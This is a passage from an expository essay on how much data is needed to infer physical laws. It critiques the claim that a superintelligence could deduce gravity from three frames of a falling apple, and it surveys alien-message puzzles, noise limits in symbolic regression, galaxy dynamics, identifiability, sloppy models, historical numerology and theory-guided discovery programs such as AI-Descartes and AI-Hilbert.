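Three frames of the apple's fall provide 57 bits in favour of acceleration over steady speed, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹² nats in favour of a pull that weakens with height over one that doesn't. Suppose that "masses attract each other, and there is a huge one below the picture" takes just 100 bits more to state than "things accelerate downwards". Its prior probability is then lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and three frames barely change that. But if the camera also recorded the Moon and planets over many nights,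 a single law of attraction would replace a separate rule for each of them and could soon make up for the extra 100 bits.

### Thinking of a law, believing it and using it

Much of the disagreement comes from what "under direct consideration" means. titotal takes the passage to say that a superintelligence would give Newton's gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal also mentions a weaker reading, in which the machine only writes down the equations, but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could do that too.

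The comparison with the monkey makes the weaker reading seem less impressive than it is. Picking a few thousand promising theories out of an astronomical number of possible ones is hard, and abilities like Riemann's and Einstein's matter for it. One commenter observed that people usually weigh three or four theories at a time, while a superintelligence could consider vastly more. General relativity could well be among them, but the frames of the apple would have contributed little, since a reasoner that good at mathematics could have listed the theory before seeing the first one.

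The passage is much weaker as a claim about probability. The three frames favour any law that predicts the right downward acceleration, so they give general relativity no advantage over simpler laws. Its rank among the hypotheses, which could be tenth or ten-millionth, depends almost entirely on the prior.

titotal proposes a more practical test, which is whether the knowledge gained from the frames could be used to achieve anything. With g known to 11%, an observer can predict that a dropped apple falls 4.9 metres in the first second, give or take half a metre. Using general relativity where it differs from Newton's theory requires numbers such as the speed of light and the mass of the Earth, and the apple's motion doesn't reveal them. An observer who had guessed the right equations would still need to measure those constants before the equations were of any use.

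### Messages from pretend aliens

Yudkowsky's broader point, that a clever reader can learn a great deal from an unfamiliar stream of data, is easier to test. Several people have tried to do so with puzzles presented as alien messages.

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, posted a binary file and gave readers two weeks to describe the process that had generated it. Readers did so in two days. The file held 2,095 numbers from a short program that works through a queue, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. If the next two numbers in the queue both have an absolute value below 2, the program takes both and adds three numbers to the end: their product plus one, and each number minus the other. Otherwise it takes only the next number and adds half of it to the end.

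The readers worked together in nearly 100 comments. One recognised that each block of 64 bits was a number in standard floating-point format. Others noticed recurring pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, found the remaining rules by experimenting with the numbers, and wrote a program of about twenty lines that reproduced all 134,080 bits.

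The solvers' inference was impressive, but they had a lot of help. They knew that a short program probably existed, and the file used a number format from Earth, floating point, which some solvers had resisted considering because aliens would be unlikely to use it. The file also recorded every step of the process without noise. The puzzle's author took the result as some evidence of the power of intelligence but thought the task was too easy, partly because the file wasn't a set of measurements from a much larger system.

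A sequel, *Challenge*, removed some of this help. Readers knew that its file came from a program about as short as the first one, built only from basic operations such as whole-number arithmetic. But the program took nearly ten minutes to run, and the file no longer consisted of easily recognisable numbers that each depended on one or two earlier ones. The author expected nobody to solve it and wanted to show how hard it is for people to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. As of May 2024, the comments contained no solution. Few people may have tried, since one commenter thought that many had used up their energy on the first puzzle. Still, because the programs were of similar length, the puzzles differed mainly in how hard it was to search for the right program.

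Another user built a file of more than a megabyte that imitated the output of an alien sensor, to test a claim that someone who understood such data could compress it better than a standard program. The file contained a photograph of a bismuth crystal, sampled through a colour filter like a digital camera's, with random noise added and the bits repackaged in groups of seven. One participant recovered a recognisable image, found the original stock photograph, and worked out the colour filter, the error-checking bits and how the noise was generated.

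That participant knew how cameras on Earth arrange their colour filters, and recognised the blocks left by JPEG compression. The puzzle's author had first prepared a stream of readings from many different sensors, but dropped it because anything other than an image seemed too hard. An image is easier to decode because a reader can make out the picture even with the wrong number of bits per group. Understanding the format also did little to improve compression. The best tailor-made method needed 712,439 bytes, compared with 713,248 for a general-purpose compressor once the data had been rearranged. About 465,000 of those bytes were noise, which knowledge of crystals or cameras could not reduce.

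*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes the largest of these experiments, which was unconnected to LessWrong. In April 2016, Heller posted a message of 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, and the message consists of seven black-and-white pages of 359 by 757 pixels each. One page lists consecutive numbers in binary and another lists prime numbers. The later pages show a wave, an alien, a telescope and some astronomical bodies, and each of these pages has two numbers at the top that give a length and a time.

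Within about five weeks, 71 people sent in 66 entries that correctly answered six questions about the senders, such as their height (2.45 metres) and lifespan (180 years). About half had worked independently, and the others had help from online discussions and a spoiler on Reddit. Heller had told everyone that the message was artificial and binary, that it came from 50 light years away, and what its radio frequency was. He also gave hints about the prime factors and the pages. He had used a variant of the Planck length and time, which physicists build from constants of nature, and it differed from the usual version by a factor of about 2.5. Most solvers still got the right sizes because they could match the numbers above the wave to the wavelength and travel time, which they knew from the frequency and distance he had given.

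The six questions also gave solvers a lot of help, because anyone who knows that the answer includes a body height will take a length above a picture of an alien to be that height. Heller acknowledged this and noted that a blind test is impossible on Earth because senders and receivers share so much of their education. In an earlier trial, the astronomer Frank Drake sent a coded picture to nine fellow scientists and got one reply, which was a coded picture of an olive in a martini glass. Heller could mark each entry right or wrong because he had written the message. He warned that a real message might have several equally plausible readings and no single correct one.

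## When the data cannot single out the true equation

Like Heller's message, a set of measurements can have several equally plausible interpretations, even when a single exact formula produced it. Sometimes the measurements are too few or too noisy, and more of them would help. In other cases, several laws would still fit equally well no matter how much more data of the same kind we collected.

### How much noise is too much

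Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues worked out how much noise makes a true law unlearnable. They generated data from a known formula, added random errors, and checked whether the true formula still had the shortest description. If another formula has a shorter description, someone who doesn't already know the true formula has no grounds for choosing it.

For a formula with k constants, fitted to N readings, they approximate the description length in nats as

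(N/2) ln(mean squared error) + ((k + 1)/2) ln N + ln(1/prior),

leaving out a term that is the same for every formula. The three terms are the costs of stating the data, the constants (plus the size of the noise, which is also unknown) and the structure.

The rival to beat is the formula with the highest prior, which in this work is a plain constant. It treats all the variation in the data as noise. Suppose the noise has variance s², and the true law's values have variance V over the measured range. The true law's mean squared error is then about s², while the constant's is about s² + V. Suppose also that the true law's structure takes D more nats to state than the constant's. The two descriptions are equally long when

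(N/2) ln(1 + V/s²) = D + ((k − 1)/2) ln N.

The left side is how much the true law shortens the description of the data, and the right side is how much length its extra constants and structure add. The left side also equals N times Shannon's limit on the information one noisy measurement can carry, in nats. A law therefore becomes unlearnable when the readings can't carry as much information as it takes to state that law instead of a constant.

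Solving for s gives the critical noise:

s = √[V ÷ (e^((2D + (k − 1) ln N)/N) − 1)].

Suppose a law has three constants, V = 1 and D is 20 nats, which makes a constant value about 500 million times more probable than the law before any data come in. With 100 readings, the exponent is (40 + 2 × 4.6)/100 = 0.492, and s is √(1/0.636), or 1.25. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone with reason to put the law's prior only 5 nats below the constant's.

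| Readings | Critical noise if D = 20 | Critical noise if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

With ten readings, the errors can be at most about a ninth the size of the signal, but with a thousand they can be four times as large as the signal. This limit, the critical noise, keeps growing with the number of readings, so enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise, provided that the true law is among the candidates.

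All these figures are upper bounds. The calculation considers only one rival, and some other formula may have a shorter description than the true law at a lower noise level. The figures for ten readings are also rough, because the approximation assumes that the data pin down the constants sharply, and ten readings hardly do that for three constants and an unknown noise level. (A simplified version of the formula, meant for large data sets, gives 0.47 where the full one gives 0.11.)

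Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues say that above the critical noise the true law can't be learned "by any method". This holds for methods that have only the data and the same prior. As the last column shows, a method with 15 nats of extra knowledge can tolerate five times as much noise with ten readings, but only 1.5 times as much with a thousand.

The simulations used two formulas, each with two input variables, and data sets of 25 to 400 points, with 40 data sets at each noise level. For one formula and 100 points, the true formula had the shortest description in every data set at low noise. From a noise level of about 0.6, other formulas had shorter descriptions in some data sets, and above 2 they did in nearly all. The output of the program that sampled probable formulas changed abruptly, from almost no constants or other trivial formulas below 2 to little else above about 3. When the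 researchers divided each noise level by the calculated critical value, the results for both formulas and all sizes of data set fell on a single curve.

*Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the bound as usually tight. However, it uses the bound only as a diagnostic, because the bound depends on the variance and prior of a law that nobody knows yet.

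They also found that some things can still be learned above the critical noise, such as which quantity influences another. They simulated two quantities, x and y, for 2,000 steps, with x influencing y but not the other way round. At the two highest noise levels, 4 and 10, the exact equations could not be learned. Yet nearly all the probable formulas for y included the previous value of x, and hardly any of those for x included y.

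At the lowest noise level, 0.04, the program also missed the exact equation, because x stayed in such a narrow range that other formulas fitted just as well. At 0.4 it found the equation. The noise in this simulation was part of the system, not measurement error, so more noise pushed x across a wider range.

### Many good formulas at once

Near the critical noise level, the formula with the shortest description is often neither the true law nor a constant. Many formulas have description lengths within a few nats of each other. They form a Rashomon set, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines as the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film that presents four views of the same murder.

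Prediction is also worst at intermediate noise levels, where the program often picks a wrong formula and the noise is still small enough that the mistake makes predictions noticeably worse. At low noise, the true law is easy to find and predicts new data as well as the noise allows. At high noise, the choice of formula hardly affects predictions. According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, the best formulas all resemble the truth when noise is low, but near the transition they give conflicting descriptions of the same data. They add that this seems to be typical of real data.

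*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise makes Rashomon sets large, and that large sets tend to contain simple models. If so, finding a simple formula that fits noisy data well is only weak evidence that the true law is simple.

### The case of the galaxies

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. The standard explanation is unseen dark matter. In a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), gravity or inertia works differently at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². Much of the argument concerns the radial acceleration relation, a close link between the acceleration astronomers observe and the acceleration the visible matter should cause. MOND predicts that the two are equal at high accelerations, and that the observed acceleration is proportional to the square root of the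 other at low accelerations.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, looked for the best formula without assuming either theory. They used exhaustive symbolic regression, which tries every formula up to a certain length. Here that meant 22.4 million formulas with at most nine symbols, fitted to 2,696 points from 147 galaxies. The best was

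observed acceleration = 0.84 × (|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x),

where x is the acceleration due to visible matter, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². A standard MOND formula, x/(1 − e^(−√(x/1.13))), had a description 58 nats longer. Taken at face value, that is odds of about 10²⁵ to 1 against it.

The researchers then ran the same search on simulated data generated from this MOND formula, with the same number of points, range and errors as the real data. Fifteen other formulas had shorter descriptions than the true one. The best of them was 6.3 nats shorter, which means odds of more than 500 to 1 against the formula that had produced the data. Eight of the top ten formulas also had the wrong slope in the limit of low accelerations. At high accelerations, most of those with the right slope predicted about 0.64 times the correct value. Desmond and colleagues concluded that the galaxy data alone can neither establish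 MOND nor rule it out.

They also thought that more points of the same kind wouldn't make the true formula rank first, because some rivals were simpler and fitted the simulated data slightly better. This is surprising, since a true law should fit best in the long run if the method treats the errors correctly. The paper mentions a small bias in how the method estimates constants, which may be the reason.

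The main limitation of the data was their range, about 8 × 10⁻¹³ to 7 × 10⁻⁹ m/s², because the theories differ most clearly outside it. Astronomers have since extended the relation down to 10⁻¹⁵ m/s² with weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of nearer ones. *The empirical laws of galaxy dynamics* (2024) reports that these measurements continue the square-root trend, as MOND predicts.

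Extending the range in the other direction has helped MOND less. *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Galaxies and Clusters* (2026) cites a study of 20 massive galaxy clusters that follow a similar relation, but with a characteristic acceleration about 17 times that of single galaxies. As of November 2026, *Strong-lensing tests of angular structure in the radial acceleration relation* (2026) describes the physical origin of the relation as still unsettled.

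The expansion of the universe poses a similar problem. For 32 measurements of the expansion rate, Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, found 38 formulas with shorter descriptions than the standard Friedmann equation, the best by 7.12 nats. For 1,590 supernovae, there were 36 such formulas, the best shorter by 4.91 nats. Desmond doesn't regard this as a refutation of the Friedmann equation. The best formulas behave almost exactly like it over the period the data cover, and their descriptions are shorter because the formulas are simpler.

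### Different equations with the same solution

Different equations can fit the same data, just as different combinations of weight and stiffness can make a blade of grass droop in the same way. A law is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out.

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, give the example of a solitary wave, a hump that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. It obeys the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water:

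u_t = −6u·u_x − u_xxx.

Here u is the height of the wave, u_t is its rate of change in time, u_x is its slope, and u_xxx is its third derivative along x. The same wave also obeys a much simpler equation, u_t = −c·u_x, which describes only a shape moving at speed c. Even a noiseless recording of the wave at every place and moment fits both equations exactly, so further readings will never help separate the candidates, unlike a third reading of the falling stone.

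There are in fact infinitely many such equations. Subtracting one of the two from the other shows that 6u·u_x + u_xxx − c·u_x is zero everywhere on this wave. Adding any multiple of that expression to either equation gives another one that the wave obeys. Scholl and colleagues proved that this is the only way uniqueness can fail, for any class of equations in which sums and differences stay in the class:

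1. If some nonzero expression in the class vanishes on all the data, adding it to a correct equation gives a second correct equation.
2. If two different equations both fit, their difference is a nonzero expression that vanishes on all the data.

So the more kinds of equation a reasoner considers, the more varied the data must be. If the equation has to be linear, the data are varied enough when none of its terms (u, u_x and so on) is a weighted sum of the others across the data. If it may involve any continuous function of those terms, the data must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of their values, which no real recording does.

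Data from a different solution can identify the true equation when a longer recording of the same solution can't. Under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a solitary wave with speed c has height c/2, so taller waves travel faster. The simpler equation allows only one speed, so a second wave of a different height is enough to rule it out.

This ambiguity also arises beyond specially chosen waves. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) describes a result about systems of linear equations in which most variables don't affect most others. Under realistic assumptions, a randomly chosen system like this has a real chance of being unidentifiable. Noise makes ambiguity more likely, because an expression then only has to be close to zero on the data to cause it. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) provides thresholds for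 judging when the noise is too high to tell whether an equation is unique.

The timing of measurements can cause the same problem. *Error analysis based on inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2022) gives an example in which one quantity swings back and forth a whole number of times between successive measurements. Every measurement gives the same value, whether the quantity completed one swing in between or fifty. Taking more measurements at the same interval would not help, but a single measurement off that schedule could.

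Some proofs guarantee a unique answer, but the data may not determine all of it. *On uniqueness in structured model learning* (Morina and Holler, 2024) studies a method that starts from a roughly correct physical model and uses a neural network to learn the missing part. The paper proves that, with complete and noiseless measurements, the method can find a unique answer that reproduces the observed behaviour. But the data determine this answer only for the states that the system passed through. For all other states, the answer depends on the method's built-in preference for simple or smooth functions.

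### Variables nobody measured

The galaxy data also show what happens when an important variable is missing. Astronomers estimate the mass of a galaxy's stars from their light by assuming a ratio of mass to light. Desmond and colleagues took the ratio for a galaxy's disk to be 0.5, give or take 25%. If the ratio is wrong for one galaxy, all its points shift together, so measuring more of them won't average the error away.

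In most versions of MOND, the gravity of a galaxy's surroundings changes the motions inside it. Desmond and colleagues simulated data with such an external field, at the same strength for all galaxies. On these data, the MOND formula that omits the field had a description 53 nats longer than the best formula's, almost as large a gap as the 58 nats in the real data. The formula's poor result on the real data could therefore come from an unrecorded external field, even if MOND is right. The 59-symbol formula that generated the simulated data did even worse, with a description 130 nats longer than that of a nine-symbol formula.

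Sometimes every variable is recorded, but the readings are too far apart in time to show which variable influences which. Guimerà and colleagues simulated 800 days of sunlight, air temperature, plant productivity and ecosystem respiration, with temperature depending on sunlight and the previous day's temperature. The formula with the shortest description used plant productivity and respiration instead of sunlight, and it predicted new data better than the true equation did. The simulated plants respond to temperature on the same day, so their activity reflects random temperature changes that sunlight doesn't.

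More days of such data would only strengthen the case for the wrong formula, because its better fit counts for more as readings accumulate. Hourly readings might show which change came first, and warming the air while keeping the sunlight fixed would show which formula is right.

### Why large-scale data hide small-scale physics

Even when the equation is right, the data may barely constrain most of its constants. In a "sloppy" model, a few combinations of constants control nearly all the predictions, and the others can change enormously with hardly any effect. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured this in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* using Fisher information, which indicates how fast a model's predictions change as its constants change. A combination with less Fisher information takes more data to determine. In models from several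 sciences, including one of signalling inside cells, the least important combinations they plotted would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data to determine as the most important one.

They traced the pattern to the scale at which a system is observed, using a model of particles that hop along a line of sites. Its seven constants are the chances that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites to the left or right in each step. If all the particles start at the same site, their positions after one step directly reveal each of the seven chances. After many steps, the positions mainly reveal the number of particles, how fast they drift as a group and how quickly they spread.

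Finer details become harder to recover the longer one waits before measuring. According to the paper's formula for late times, waiting 100 times as long reduces the number of measurements needed to determine the drift to a tenth. But the rate of spreading takes ten times as many measurements, and any lopsidedness in the hops takes a thousand times as many.

Consider two rules for the hops:

- A particle is equally likely to stay put or to move one, two or three sites either way.
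- A particle is equally likely to stay put or to move one or three sites either way, and it never moves two.

Suppose the true rule is the one that allows moves of two sites. After one step, two particles in seven will be exactly two sites from the start. Seeing one such particle rules out the other rule, so three or four particles are usually enough to identify the true one. But both rules have the same average hop (zero) and variance (4), so after 100 steps they produce almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites. By the log-odds calculation used for the stone, gaining 5 nats would then take about 27 million particles.

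The same loss of detail makes a simple law possible. Predicting how the particles will spread requires only the variance of the hops, because all rules with the same average and variance lead to the same diffusion equation. Scientists could therefore find that equation without knowing anything about individual hops. Similarly, Machta and colleagues point out that a diffusion measurement can't reveal the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and that nobody needs that angle to understand diffusion.

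A model of a magnet with 13 constants behaved similarly. As the researchers looked at sites further apart, only two combinations of the constants remained easy to measure, one related to temperature and the other to the magnetic field. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this is why the world is understandable, since simple theories can describe the large-scale behaviour of complicated small-scale processes.

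A few large-scale observations can therefore be enough to find a large-scale law while containing almost no information about the smaller-scale processes that produce it. An apple consists of roughly 10²⁵ atoms, but its path through the air would look the same under many different theories of atoms.

Different measurements can remove the obstacle. Machta and colleagues point out that the pattern appears only when experiments observe collective behaviour, and that there is no reason to expect it when each experiment measures a single constant. They also note that many sciences lack the clear gap between small and large scales that lets physicists derive a simpler law systematically. Biology often lacks this gap. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) warns that the sloppiness that makes a biological model's predictions reliable also weakens the link between a good fit and the real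 mechanism. It recommends comparing such a model with simpler ones of the same system before drawing conclusions about how the system works.

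## How prior knowledge takes the place of data

Knowledge from other sources can sometimes single out one formula in cases like the galaxy example, where more measurements of the same kind would not have done so. Without it, it is hard to tell a law from a coincidence, as the history of two formulas derived from a handful of numbers shows.

### Balmer's lines and Bode's planets

In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Jakob Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. He had started from four wavelengths, which the physicist Anders Ångström had measured very exactly. Balmer looked for a common factor and found that multiplying 364.56 nanometres by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 gives all four. Writing 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32 reveals the pattern. The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

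wavelength = 364.56 nm × m²/(m² − 4).

| m | Formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.208 | 656.210 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.074 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

The largest disagreement is about one part in 40,000.

More than a century earlier, Johann Titius and Johann Bode had publicised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance, it is

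distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k,

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception, with a distance of 0.4 and no second term.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | in antiquity |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | in antiquity |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | in antiquity |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | in antiquity |
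| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | in antiquity |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.22 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.07 | 1846 |

Neither Balmer's formula nor Titius's was based on a theory. Balmer expected the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines to be in simple numerical ratios. Titius assumed that something undiscovered lay between Mars and Jupiter because he expected the Creator to have left no gaps.

In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to judge formulas that match measurements but have no explanation yet. By his rule of thumb, if a formula matches a measurement to one part in N, and the mismatch is no larger than the expected error, the odds that the match is not a coincidence rise by a factor of about N. The resulting odds may still be low, because they also depend on the prior odds, which are lower for more complicated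 formulas.

Fixing the constant 364.56 uses up one of Balmer's four wavelengths. The other three each match to about one part in 40,000, which gives a combined factor of 40,000³, or 46 bits of evidence. The fraction m²/(m² − 4) has nine symbols. At the earlier rate of 4.3 bits per symbol, specifying it takes 39 bits, plus a few more to specify that m starts at 3. The three matches therefore provide slightly more bits of evidence than the formula takes to specify.

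Bode's rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in tenths of the Earth's distance, as 4 + 3 × 2^k. The Earth's distance sets the unit, and the rule matches the five other planets known in 1772 to about 4%, or one part in 25, which amounts to only 23 bits in total. The formula's seven symbols take 30 bits to encode, and the exception for Mercury and the empty place at k = 3 take more. The rule must also be treated as an approximation, since astronomers knew the relative distances much more accurately than 4%.

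At the time, the two formulas differed mainly in how precisely they fitted the data. But a different set of symbols could easily erase Balmer's lead of a few bits, so a cautious contemporary would have waited for more data.

Precision alone isn't enough either. Good mentions a 1951 formula that gives the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's as 6π⁵. It is accurate to one part in 50,000, slightly better than Balmer's, but it matches only one number. That match provides 16 bits, while specifying the formula's five symbols takes 22. Later measurements showed that the formula is not exact.

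Good also had his own formula for the fraction by which a neutron is heavier than a proton. It matched the 1989 measurements to at least one part in 160,000. He put its prior probability between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800, and calculated odds of between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in its favour. The formula gives 0.0013784134, but current measurements give 0.0013784195, and the difference is more than ten times the remaining uncertainty. Good had set the prior too high for an exact law, even though he was a specialist and tried to be strict with himself.

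New observations distinguished Balmer's formula from Bode's much more clearly. For m = 7, Balmer calculated a fifth line at 396.97 nm. He had never heard of such a line, and thought that either hydrogen didn't emit it under ordinary conditions or his formula wasn't general. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet. Five further lines matched to within 0.1%, which adds about 50 bits of evidence without adding anything to the formula.

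Bode's rule also predicted the approximate distances of Uranus and Ceres. Those successes brought the evidence for it to about 32 bits, roughly the number needed to specify the formula, and astronomers widely accepted it. Neptune's distance then differed from the prediction by more than six times the rule's usual error, which removes roughly 30 bits by Good's rule of thumb. Good classed Bode's rule with hypotheses that are probably wrong but may point to something better. Some simulations of planet formation suggest that stable planetary systems tend to follow rules of this type, but some astronomers consider Bode's rule a coincidence.

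Balmer's success was also limited to the kind of lines he had data for. He suspected that the 4 in his formula was the square of a second whole number n, and proposed m²/(m² − n²) multiplied by the same constant. When Friedrich Paschen measured lines with n = 3 in 1908, their wavelengths were 9/4 times what this general formula predicts, because the constant is proportional to n². All of Balmer's data had n = 2, so they could not show how the constant depends on n.

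### What units and symmetries rule out

Urbain Le Verrier used the law of gravity and irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet, Neptune, should be. Johann Galle found it within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. Le Verrier needed no observations of Neptune because the law connected its position to the motion of Uranus.

Much weaker knowledge can also save data. Suppose we know only that the time p a planet takes to go round its star depends on its distance d, the star's mass M and the gravitational constant G, and that the formula is a product of powers:

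p = C × G^a × M^b × d^c.

The units on both sides must agree, and p is in seconds. G has units of m³/(kg·s²), so

1. seconds require −2a = 1, which makes a = −1/2;
2. kilograms must cancel, so b − a = 0 and b = −1/2;
3. metres must cancel, so 3a + c = 0 and c = 3/2.

The law is therefore p = C√(d³/GM), and a single observed orbit determines that C is 2π. If the exponents of d, G and M could each be any multiple of one half from −3 to 3, there would be 2,197 possible formulas. Only one of them has the right units, so checking the units saves 11 bits of data.

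This argument depends on knowing which quantities matter. If the speed of light c might also matter, p could depend in any way on GM/(dc²), because that quantity has no units. It is about 10⁻⁸ for the Earth's orbit, so its effect would be hard to notice. If the planet's own mass matters, the units also don't constrain how p depends on the ratio of the two masses.

Symmetries narrow the candidates further. If the laws are the same everywhere, the force between two bodies on a line depends only on their separation, meaning the distance and direction from one to the other. Testing ten evenly spaced positions for each body then requires measuring 19 separations instead of 100 combinations of positions. Conservation of momentum makes the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, so a learner that finds the force law for one body can derive the law for the other.

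### Fitting first and checking against theory afterwards

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of the same name that uses a more complete background theory, written as axioms. Symbolic regression first produces several formulas that fit a small data set, and a theorem prover then tries to derive each one from the axioms. If the prover can't derive a formula, the program estimates how far the formula's predictions are from those of the law that does follow from the axioms, both within the range of the data and beyond it.

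One test of the program was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the masses of both. For the eight planets of the solar system, the best formula was p = √(0.1319d³), with the period in thousands of days and the distance in units of the Earth's. It was never off by more than 0.7%, but it leaves out the masses. Because all eight planets orbit the same star, which is far heavier than any of them, the data contain almost no information about how mass affects the period. Around a star four times as heavy, planets at the same distances would have periods half as long, so the formula's predictions would be about twice the true values.

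For four pairs of stars, the program listed three formulas that fitted to within about 0.5%. The two with the smallest errors were complicated and wrong. The third was

p = √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)),

and it was the only one that depended correctly on both masses and the distance. Judging by fit alone would have put it last. The prover could not derive even this formula, since the exact law has 1 in place of 0.9967. Symmetry would have settled that, because the period can't depend on which star we call number one.

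Theory can be a reason to prefer a formula that fits the data less closely. In a test on ten measurements of how much methane sticks to mica, one formula was off by at most 4.9% and another by up to 12.6%, but the prover could derive the second from the chemist Irving Langmuir's assumptions about how molecules land on a surface and leave it. The first formula gives a negative amount of gas at very low pressures, where there were no measurements.

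In both tests, the axioms came from textbooks, and they helped most where the data gave no information. But AI-Descartes uses them only to evaluate formulas it has already found.

### Searching with data and theory together

Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, combined the two steps. Their program, AI-Hilbert, works with laws and axioms that are polynomial equations. For Kepler's third law, the axioms are:

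- m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, which locates the centre of mass
- F_g(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂, the law of gravity
- F_c = m₂d₂w², the force needed to keep a body on a circular path
- F_g = F_c, the balance of the two
- wp = 1, which links frequency and period (in units that hide the 2π)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two bodies from their centre of mass. Each axiom can be rearranged as "polynomial = 0". If we multiply these polynomials by any other polynomials and add up the results, the sum must also be zero whenever the axioms hold, so it is a law that follows from them. AI-Hilbert looks for a law q = 0 that contains only measurable quantities and minimises

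(sum of |q| over the data points) + λ × (distance from q to the nearest law that follows from the axioms).

λ sets how much weight the theory gets. When all the axioms are equations, the unknown coefficients enter the problem linearly, so standard optimisation software can solve it. The multipliers that the software finds form a proof of the law.

The program needs no data when it has a complete and correct theory. For example, it derived the formula for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves from three axioms, one of which came from general relativity. The computation involved 416,392 possible terms. Writing the problem into memory took four hours, and solving it took under seven seconds.

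To measure how much data the axioms replace, the researchers removed some of them and gave AI-Hilbert exact, computer-generated data that obeyed Kepler's law.

| Axioms available | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
| All except m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ | 46 |
| None | 71 |

The value of an axiom therefore depends on which others are present. Adding four of the axioms saves 25 points, and then adding the fifth saves the other 46. The researchers' explanation is that the contribution of m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ to the proof is about as complicated as Kepler's law itself, so finding the law without that axiom is nearly as hard as finding it from scratch.

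In both cases, AI-Hilbert returned wrong laws below the threshold and the exact correct law at the threshold. The wrong laws still fitted all the available points almost perfectly, so their error on the data didn't show that they were wrong.

These counts apply only to this search, and Cory-Wright and colleagues don't claim that 46 or 71 would carry over to other problems. A polynomial of degree four in the five measured quantities can have 126 coefficients, and each exact data point provides one equation for them. Searching a smaller set of formulas would require fewer points, and noisy data would require more.

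They argue that, in general, an axiom does as much as infinitely many data points to reject laws that conflict with it, but nothing to choose among the laws that agree with it. In some statistical problems, one can prove that prior knowledge reduces the data needed. Suppose someone has to fill in the gaps in a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If they know nothing about the pattern, they need all million entries, because any missing entry could be anything. If they know that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, several thousand random entries can be enough.

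### When the theory is incomplete or wrong

Le Verrier later tried the same method on the small part of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory leaves unexplained. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's law of gravity was wrong. The two cases looked alike beforehand, since in both a trusted theory disagreed slightly with the observations.

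AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are correct and complete, so it would reject a true formula that conflicts with them. However, its researchers showed how data can expose a wrong theory. Relativity predicts that a moving clock runs slow. The researchers used seven measurements of this effect, at speeds of up to 36 metres per second, to obtain four candidate formulas. Then they replaced the axiom that light always has the same speed with a Newtonian one, in which a light source's motion adds to the light's speed. The altered theory is consistent but predicts that moving clocks don't slow down, and none of the four formulas was compatible with it.

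One of the program's candidates for the effect was −0.00563v², in parts per 10¹⁵, which is very close to Einstein's formula at low speeds, but the program did not find the full formula. At 36 metres per second, the rest of Einstein's formula changes the result by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its value, far too little for these measurements to detect. The full formula therefore had to come from the axioms.

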